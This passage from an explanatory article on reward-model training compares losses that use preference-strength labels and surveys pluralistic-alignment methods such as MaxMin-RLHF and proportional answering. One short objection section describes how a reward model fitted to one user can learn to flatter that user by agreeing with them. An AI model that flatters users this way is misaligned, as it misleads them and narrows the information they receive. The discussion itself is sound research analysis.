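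In the experiments on geometric averaging, the soft labels were the larger PaLM 2 model's probabilities of picking each response, not shares of human votes. A label of 0.75 therefore expressed one model's uncertainty. Geometric averaging handled this kind of uncertainty well in the experiments, where the same model also judged the results. They didn't test it on a panel in which a quarter of the people firmly prefer the other response.

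### Margins

Meta used strength labels as margins when it trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023. For an annotator who prefers A, the loss is

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ − m)

where the margin m is the number Meta attached to the annotator's grade, at most 1 in one version and 3 in the other. The margin shifts the loss curve to the right, so the reward model must reach a larger gap before the loss becomes small. At a gap of 1, the slope is −0.27 with no margin, −0.50 with a margin of 1 and −0.88 with a margin of 3.

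The loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond the margin, so the margin is not a target for the gap. The loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap only if some annotators disagree. In the example, when the margins equal the strength labels, the best-fitting gap is 1.71, which is larger than the 1.10 that fits the votes alone, even though the dissenter has the strongest preference.

Margins tend to help the side that is already ahead, because one annotation's pull on the gap can never exceed 1. At a gap of 1.10, the dissenter's pull is already 0.75, and a margin of 3 raises it only to 0.98. Each of the other three has a pull of 0.25, which a margin of 1 raises to 0.48.

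Khorasani and colleagues point out that a margin loss does not describe how likely each label is. If σ(Δ − m) were the probability that an annotator gives A the grade m, the probabilities of all six possible labels would have to add up to 1, but at a gap of Δ = 3 they add up to 2.1. A margin loss therefore gives no predicted probabilities to check the labels against, as there are for vote shares. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* use fixed cut-offs between the grades, which give the labels probabilities that do add up to 1.

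### Weights

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues move the strength label outside the logarithm:

L(Δ) = −m · log σ(Δ)

This is the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. It has the same effect as counting a "much better" comparison three times. In the example, the one vote for B counts three times and balances the three votes for A, so the best-fitting gap is 0. A strong minority can cancel out a mild majority under this loss, but not under the margin loss.

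Weights do not make the reward gap larger when every annotator feels strongly. If all four annotators had said "much better" and still split three to one, the weights would cancel and the gap would be 1.10, the same as if they had split that way with all four saying "slightly better". Weights affect which pairs the reward model gets right when it cannot fit them all.

Meta used a crude form of weighting for Llama 3. According to Liu and colleagues, its annotators chose between four grades of preference strength, but training treated the top two grades as identical and discarded comparisons given the bottom two, in effect using weights of 1 and 0.

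### A matched comparison of the losses

Wang and colleagues compared these losses on the same prompts and responses, starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also trained a regression model, which fits numbers by squared error. For a signed strength label s, a regression loss would be

L(Δ) = (Δ − s)²

The best-fitting gap under this loss is the average label, which is 0 in the example. Whitfill and Slocum used this form with prices. Wang and colleagues instead fitted each response's score to its helpfulness rating, so the gap between two responses comes from the difference in their ratings. These scores have a fixed meaning, with 4 indicating a perfectly helpful response. Scores from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be compared only between responses to the same prompt.

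The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent. For the right-hand column, Wang and colleagues first trained the regression model, then continued training it with a Bradley-Terry loss.

| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |

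Weighting did best among the Bradley-Terry losses, and regression did about as well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it. But the differences are small, and each figure is the best RewardBench score among several saved versions of a model, which favours lucky results. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the chatbots' scores of 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, an automated test of answer quality, were not detectably different, given standard errors of about 1.7.

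To explain why margins did worse than weights, Wang and colleagues consider a pair with a gap of 1 that annotators called "much better". The reward model ranks it correctly, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. They suggest that such a high loss could push the model away from correct predictions. The slopes, −0.88 for the margin loss and −0.81 for the weighted loss, do not support this explanation, because both losses widen the gap in the right direction.

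The losses differ more on other pairs. If the model already favours the preferred response by 3, the slope is −0.50 for the margin loss and −0.14 for the weighted loss. If it wrongly favours the other response by 3, the slopes are −1.0 and −2.9. Weighting thus concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, which are the kind of mistake RewardBench counts.

Weighting may also help for reasons that have little to do with intensity. Wang and colleagues note that annotators make more mistakes when they report slight preferences, so giving these labels less weight reduces the influence of errors. The same effect could explain the gain that Kaufmann and colleagues obtained from ranking comparisons by agreement.

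The comparison also can't show how the losses handle disagreement, because Wang and colleagues had already removed most of it with the same filter as in HelpSteer3. The example pair would have entered training as "A slightly better", with no record of the dissenting vote.

Their best setup in the table scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7 when they kept the pairs with a wide spread, which they had filtered out, and to 92.3 when they used all annotations instead of the closest three. But every RewardBench pair has one official winner, so a cleaner majority signal would probably help there even if the removed votes were sincere.

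### Separate roles for strength and noise

The losses so far use a single number per annotation or pair. In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that uses two. The strength label k sets a margin, and a noise scale q, which depends only on the prompt, divides the gap. They tried two positions for the margin:

- Advantage-only: L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ/q − k)
- Whole-residual: L(Δ) = −log σ((Δ − k)/q)

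Suppose the label is "better", so k is 2, and the prompt's noise scale, q, is also 2. The advantage-only loss requires a gap of 4 to clear the margin, because it measures the margin in units of noise. The whole-residual loss requires a gap of 2 whatever the noise scale. In that loss, q determines how strongly training widens the gap. The slope at the margin is −1/(2q), so it is −1 when q is 0.5 and −0.25 when q is 2.

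The right version depends on what annotators mean by "better". They may mean an improvement of a certain size, or one that is clear despite their uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their audit of strength labels cannot distinguish between these meanings.

Since most prompts have only one pair of responses, Khorasani and colleagues pool information across prompts to fit the scale, in four steps:

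1. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot chatbots, each on four of the groups, with margins but with q fixed at 1.
2. For each comparison, they calculate the reward gap according to the pilot that did not train on that prompt.
3. They train a small network to predict q from the prompt. It minimises the whole-residual loss with the pilots' gaps held fixed, plus a penalty for moving q away from 1. They keep q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.
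4. They freeze this network and train the final chatbot.

Step 3 raises q where the pilots' gaps fall short of the margin and lowers it where they exceed the margin. If the margin is 2 and the pilot's gap is 1, raising q from 1 to 2 reduces the loss from 1.31 to 0.97. If the gap is 3 with the same margin, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. In an earlier attempt, Khorasani and colleagues trained q together with the chatbot, without the constraint on the mean. Most gaps fell short of their margins, so q rose to nearly 2 for almost every prompt and no longer distinguished one prompt from another.

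Response length can also distort the scale. DPO adds up log-probability ratios over the tokens (words or word fragments) in a response, so the gaps between scores vary more when response lengths vary more. Khorasani and colleagues construct an example where two prompts have identical preferences and margins, but the one with more varied response lengths receives a larger q. Their best version therefore divides each response's score by the number of tokens in the response.

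The next table shows win rates against ordinary DPO for chatbots built from Llama 3.1 8B, based on scores from the Skywork reward model. SimPO is an existing method that also averages over tokens but doesn't use strength labels.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margin and noise scale, advantage-only | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Margin and noise scale, whole-residual | 59.4% | 55.8% |
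| Margin and length correction | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margin, length correction and noise scale, whole-residual | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |

The 65.3 per cent is the more reliable of the two headline figures, because Khorasani and colleagues used the 400 prompts behind the other figure to choose between versions. The noise scale added 9 points on the 800 prompts with the length correction, but only 1 point without it. The version without the correction used a scale from pilots based on a smaller model, which may have lowered its score. The benefit of the strength labels is less clear, because margins with the length correction did about as well as SimPO. All the results come from one training run per method, and the full method also requires training five pilots.

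Khorasani and colleagues caution that the fitted scale does not necessarily measure annotator noise. It may reflect uncertain annotations, difficult tasks or unclear prompts, but also errors by the pilots that are unrelated to the annotators. The fitting uses neither disagreement between annotators nor repeated judgments from the same person. The researchers also show that the procedure can assign different scales to two prompts on which the pilots exceeded the margin by the same amount.

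One of their experiments supports this caution. They trained another network to predict how widely the annotators' labels varied on each comparison, and derived q from its predictions. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation when the network was given just the prompt, and 0.027 when it was also given the responses. A small chatbot trained with the prompt-based scale nonetheless won 56 per cent of comparisons with DPO on the 400 prompts and 54 per cent on the 800. A noise scale can evidently accompany better results without tracking disagreement. However, HelpSteer3 is a poor dataset for detecting a link between the scale and disagreement, because NVIDIA had already removed the strongest disagreements from it.

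### What each loss assumes

The last column of this table gives the best-fitting gap for the example pair, in which three annotators find A slightly better and one finds B much better.

| Use of the label | Loss when A is preferred | What the label has to measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share as target | −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ) | How often people who share one preference choose A | 1.10 |
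| Grade as target | The same, with the grade as p | Each annotator's unbiased estimate of the vote share | 0.25 |
| Strength as target (MMPO) | The same, with σ(2.2k) as p | The reward gap, in equal steps of 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Geometric averaging | −log σ((2p − 1) · Δ) | How far to trust the majority's choice | No finite value |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − k) | The smallest acceptable gap | 1.71 |
| Weight | −k · log σ(Δ) | How important or reliable the comparison is | 0 |
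| Regression | (Δ − s)² | The reward gap itself, on a scale that everyone shares | 0 |
| Margin with noise scale | −log σ((Δ − k)/q) | For k, the smallest acceptable gap; for q, how loosely to enforce it | 2.56 if q is 2 |

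## What can developers aim for when people disagree?

A reward model gives each response a single score, whichever loss the developer uses, so training moves a chatbot towards one answer for everybody. When people want different things, a developer may prefer another goal. Pluralistic alignment is the search for such goals, with the aim of building AI systems that serve people with different values and views.

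### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

- **Presenting the range.** The chatbot gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if many people would agree with it. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of views the public finds acceptable.
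- **Following a given view.** The chatbot answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. This is steerable pluralism.
- **Matching a population.** The chatbot gives each answer as often as the people in a chosen population would. This is distributional pluralism.

Suppose 75 per cent of annotators prefer a short answer to a question and 25 per cent prefer a long one. Suppose also that a user asks for a joke about a religion, and 60 per cent of annotators want the chatbot to tell one while 40 per cent want it to refuse.

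| Aim | Short or long answer | Joke or refusal | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the range | Short answer first, details below | A mild joke, with a note on why some people object | Judgements of which answers are acceptable |
| Follow a given view | The length the user asks for | The rule that the user or the website's owner sets | Votes linked to the views behind them |
| Match a population | Short 75% of the time | Joke 60% of the time | Vote shares from a representative sample |

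Presenting the range suits neither case well. A response that contains both the short answer and the details is a long answer, which most people did not want, and a chatbot can't both tell a joke and refuse to tell it. Presenting the range works better for questions of advice or opinion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives already, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to do this deliberately. The main danger is false balance, where a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

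Votes between two responses are the wrong data for this aim because they don't show whether the losing response was acceptable. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the response listed third was the top choice on 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority found it acceptable on 73.

Steering could give everyone answers of the length they like. For the joke, somebody still has to decide which settings to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues would rule some out, such as hate speech. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in a chatbot's output is not evidence that it faithfully represents the view behind a setting. For example, a chatbot told to answer as a conservative might produce a caricature that few conservatives would accept.

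### Vote shares as proportions

Matching a population is the aim for which a vote share is the natural target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes it as

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_people(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group the model should match. With two responses and people who know what they want, the right-hand side is the vote share. A developer who wants to simulate a survey needs exactly this number, and it requires no assumption about how much anyone cares.

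Standard training reaches this target only by coincidence. If 75 per cent of people prefer the short answer, the best-fitting reward gap is log 3. When the starting model gives both answers equally often and the drift penalty β is 1, the trained chatbot gives the short answer 75 per cent of the time. With the same starting model and a β of 0.1, it gives the long answer about once in 59,000 responses. If the starting model already matched the population, training with a β of 1 would push the short answer from 75 to 90 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment makes models match populations less well.

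Matching the split of preferences in the population can be a poor aim when users want a good answer. Suppose 75 per cent of users prefer short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and a chatbot can't tell which kind of user is asking. If it always gives the short answer, it satisfies 75 per cent of them. If it gives short answers at random 75 per cent of the time, it satisfies only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. Random refusals are even worse, because they protect hardly anyone. A user who asks for a joke three times, with a 40 per cent chance of refusal each time, has a 94 per cent chance of getting it.

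A vote share is a poor basis for choosing the single best answer. An answer wins with either 51 or 99 per cent of the vote, and neither share shows whether the minority is mildly disappointed or seriously harmed. To choose the best answer, a developer needs average utility or another standard that votes alone don't supply.

### Answering in proportion to support

With three or more responses, pairwise vote shares no longer determine how many people like each response best. In the earlier example, two people had opposite rankings, so every pair was tied whether A was both people's second choice or one person's favourite.

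Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work around this by calculating an upper limit on the share of people who favour each response. Everyone whose favourite is response A votes for it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the smallest vote share A receives against any other response. The chatbot then gives each response with a probability proportional to its limit.

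In the earlier example with three responses, A is the favourite of 60 per cent of people, B of 30 per cent and C of 10 per cent. A wins 60 per cent of the vote against each of the others, and B wins 90 per cent against C. The limits are therefore 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. These add up to 110, so they are scaled down to total 100, and the chatbot gives A 55 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and C 9 per cent. This is close to the true proportions, and the method doesn't require knowing who cast which vote. The proportions are exact if all but two of the responses each lose to some other response by a unanimous vote.

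Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose a response that beats all the others. They therefore add a setting that moves gradually from proportional answers to the majority's choice. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The fully proportional version gave every film at least 49 per cent of its fair share, and its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time. Standard training raised that rate to 78 per cent but gave some films no share at all.

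The results for language models were weaker. GPT-4.1 imitated annotators who preferred different styles on a set of everyday instructions. The worst-treated group got 50 per cent of its fair share, compared with 38 per cent under DPO. When the simulated annotators differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent.

The method also assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and always chooses according to it. If everybody slightly prefers the short answer but picks the long one a quarter of the time, the chatbot will give long answers a quarter of the time, although nobody prefers them. Developers could detect this mistake only by asking the same people twice.

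### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

To steer a chatbot, or to protect a minority from being outvoted, a developer needs to know which votes belong together. The simplest method is to ask annotators about their background and train a reward model for each demographic group. Another is to infer the groups from the votes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and repeat two steps:

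1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's votes.
2. Retrain each reward model on the votes of the people assigned to it.

This takes no demographic data, but every vote needs an annotator's ID, each annotator has to vote several times, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, two groups worked better than three or five.

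A developer can go further and fit a reward function for each user. No single user casts enough votes to train a whole reward model, so these methods assume that each user's tastes are a mixture of a few common components. According to Halpern and colleagues, a handful of a user's preferences is then enough to estimate the mixture. They also describe a method that doesn't use user IDs. It trains a small collection of reward models so that, for any two responses A and B, the fraction of models that score A higher matches A's share of the vote. The collection preserves the disagreement even though each model ranks responses consistently.

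### Helping the worst-off group

Separate reward models don't settle what a single chatbot should do for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues propose to maximise the reward of the group that fares worst:

maximise over chatbots: (lowest average reward of any group) − β · (drift from the starting model)

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current chatbot, regardless of the group's size, and updates the chatbot to increase that reward.

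In a small experiment with film reviews, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced reviews that were positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with opposed tastes. As the majority grew from half the annotators to ten elevenths, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The resulting chatbot won 55 per cent of comparisons with the original model when GPT-4 judged by the majority's taste and 45 per cent when it judged by the minority's. A chatbot trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 58 and 60 per cent respectively, but its training data came from groups of equal size. A chatbot trained with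 a single reward model on equal groups is a fairer comparison, and it won 56 and 52 per cent. With only 50 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance.

### Comparing rewards between groups

Splitting annotators into groups can remove the disagreement between groups from each group's data. But developers still infer each group's rewards from how often its members vote for each response, and MaxMin-RLHF then compares these rewards across groups as if they were on one scale.

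Suppose the developer has sorted the annotators correctly. The short-answer group votes for the short answer 90 per cent of the time, and the long-answer group votes for the long one 99 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry training gives the two groups reward gaps of 2.20 and 4.60. The training determines only these gaps, so the developer can add any constant to one group's scores without changing the predicted votes, but doing so can change which group looks worst off. The next table shows the best mix of answers under the MaxMin rule, without a drift penalty, for three ways of setting the zero point of the scores.

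| Where each group's scores are zero | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the answer it likes less | 68% | 32% |
| Midway between the two answers | 50% | 50% |
| At the answer it likes more | 32% | 68% |

All three rows fit the votes equally well. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group has to decide what it means for two groups to be equally well off, because the votes don't contain that information.

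The unit is just as uncertain as the zero. A gap of 4.60 instead of 2.20 doesn't mean that the long-answer group cares twice as much, since its members may just be more consistent or more alike. If each group voted unanimously, the size of both gaps would depend on the developer's regularisation. Averaging the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, avoids the problem with the zero but not the one with the unit. Here the short answer scores higher by 0.75 × 2.20 − 0.25 × 4.60 = 0.50, but if the long-answer group's true gap were 7, the long answer would score higher.

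Grouping annotators is still informative. When three quarters of them are in the short-answer group, about 32 per cent of all votes go to the long answer, and grouping shows that most of those votes come from a separate group. Grouping is also enough for steering, because a chatbot that gives each group its own answer needs only that group's ranking of the responses. Preference intensity becomes relevant again when several groups must share one answer and the developer weighs their rewards against each other.

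### Effects on trained models

Most of these methods have used only simulated annotators. But for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models with DPO on different versions of the ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results from 0 to 1.

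The models' scores differed slightly but consistently depending on who rated the responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These scores measure how well each model meets GPT-4o-mini's standard, so they don't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

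The way of combining ratings had a larger effect. About three people had rated each response on a five-point scale.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | 0.242 |
| The average, rounded to a whole grade | 0.229 |
| The most common rating | 0.158 |
| One rating at random | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses useful information in disagreement, but the table supports a more modest conclusion. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as using one per response, and raters were unanimous on only about 15 per cent of responses, so the last row may mostly show the effect of having little data.

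Comparing averages with majorities is more informative, because both use one rating per response. When three people gave three different grades, as often happens, Ali and colleagues picked one at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than a single random rating. Averaging uses all three grades and cancels some of the noise. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges minority opinions into one number. Most of the improvement could therefore come from better use of noisy ratings rather than from preserving distinct points of view.

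Finer scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with five grades, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Ali and colleagues made the coarser versions by merging grades, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-grade version. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" removes the difference DPO needs to rank one response above another, so a coarser scale probably left fewer training pairs. The result suggests grades of strength contain information worth keeping, but it can't show whether they measure how much people care.

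Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested separate rewards more directly, though on a very small scale. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and made 971 comparisons. They sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a reward model for each. Accuracy rose from 46.9 per cent with a single reward model to 67.9 per cent with three, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

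The single reward model did worse than a coin toss, so it was easy to beat. With about 15 raters in the test set, the narrower gap could also be due to chance. Gopinadh and colleagues describe their data as noise-free, with a majority and two minorities, but the three groups had 20 members each and followed their own preferences only 80 to 85 per cent of the time. The researchers modelled the rewards with logistic regression and did not train a chatbot on them. The study shows that one simple model can't fit three opposed tastes, but it is weak evidence about larger reward models or real people.

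### Objections and replies

Training and running several reward models costs more than using one. Newer methods reduce this expense. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which adapts one model to a group from a few examples, and *MPO* (2025) mixes preferences in a step after training. Data may be the larger expense. To get 1,000 votes from a group that makes up 5 per cent of annotators, a developer has to collect 20,000 votes or recruit that group specially.

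**Privacy.** Linking someone's votes creates a record of that person's opinions, even without a name. Ali and colleagues let participants decline any demographic question, which protects them but leaves gaps in the data. Proportional answers avoid the problem because they work with anonymous votes. A steerable chatbot can rely on what users request instead of guessing which group they belong to.

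**Flattery.** A reward model fitted to one user's votes will learn to agree with that user if the user rewards agreement. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see, and cite calls to limit personalisation. One sensible limit follows from the distinction Sorensen and colleagues draw between correct and reasonable answers. A chatbot could adapt its length, tone and choice among reasonable views to the user, but give everyone the same answer to a question with one correct answer, such as the dose of a medicine.

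Demographic categories are a convenient way to define groups, but people within them disagree a great deal. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within each group they compared, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. A reward model for "conservatives" would therefore average over many different opinions, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories encourage stereotypes. Inferring groups from votes avoids these labels, but the developer still decides how many groups to look for. This choice matters a great deal under the MaxMin rule, because a minority can determine what the chatbot does if it gets its own group, but can still be outvoted if the algorithm merges it into a larger one.
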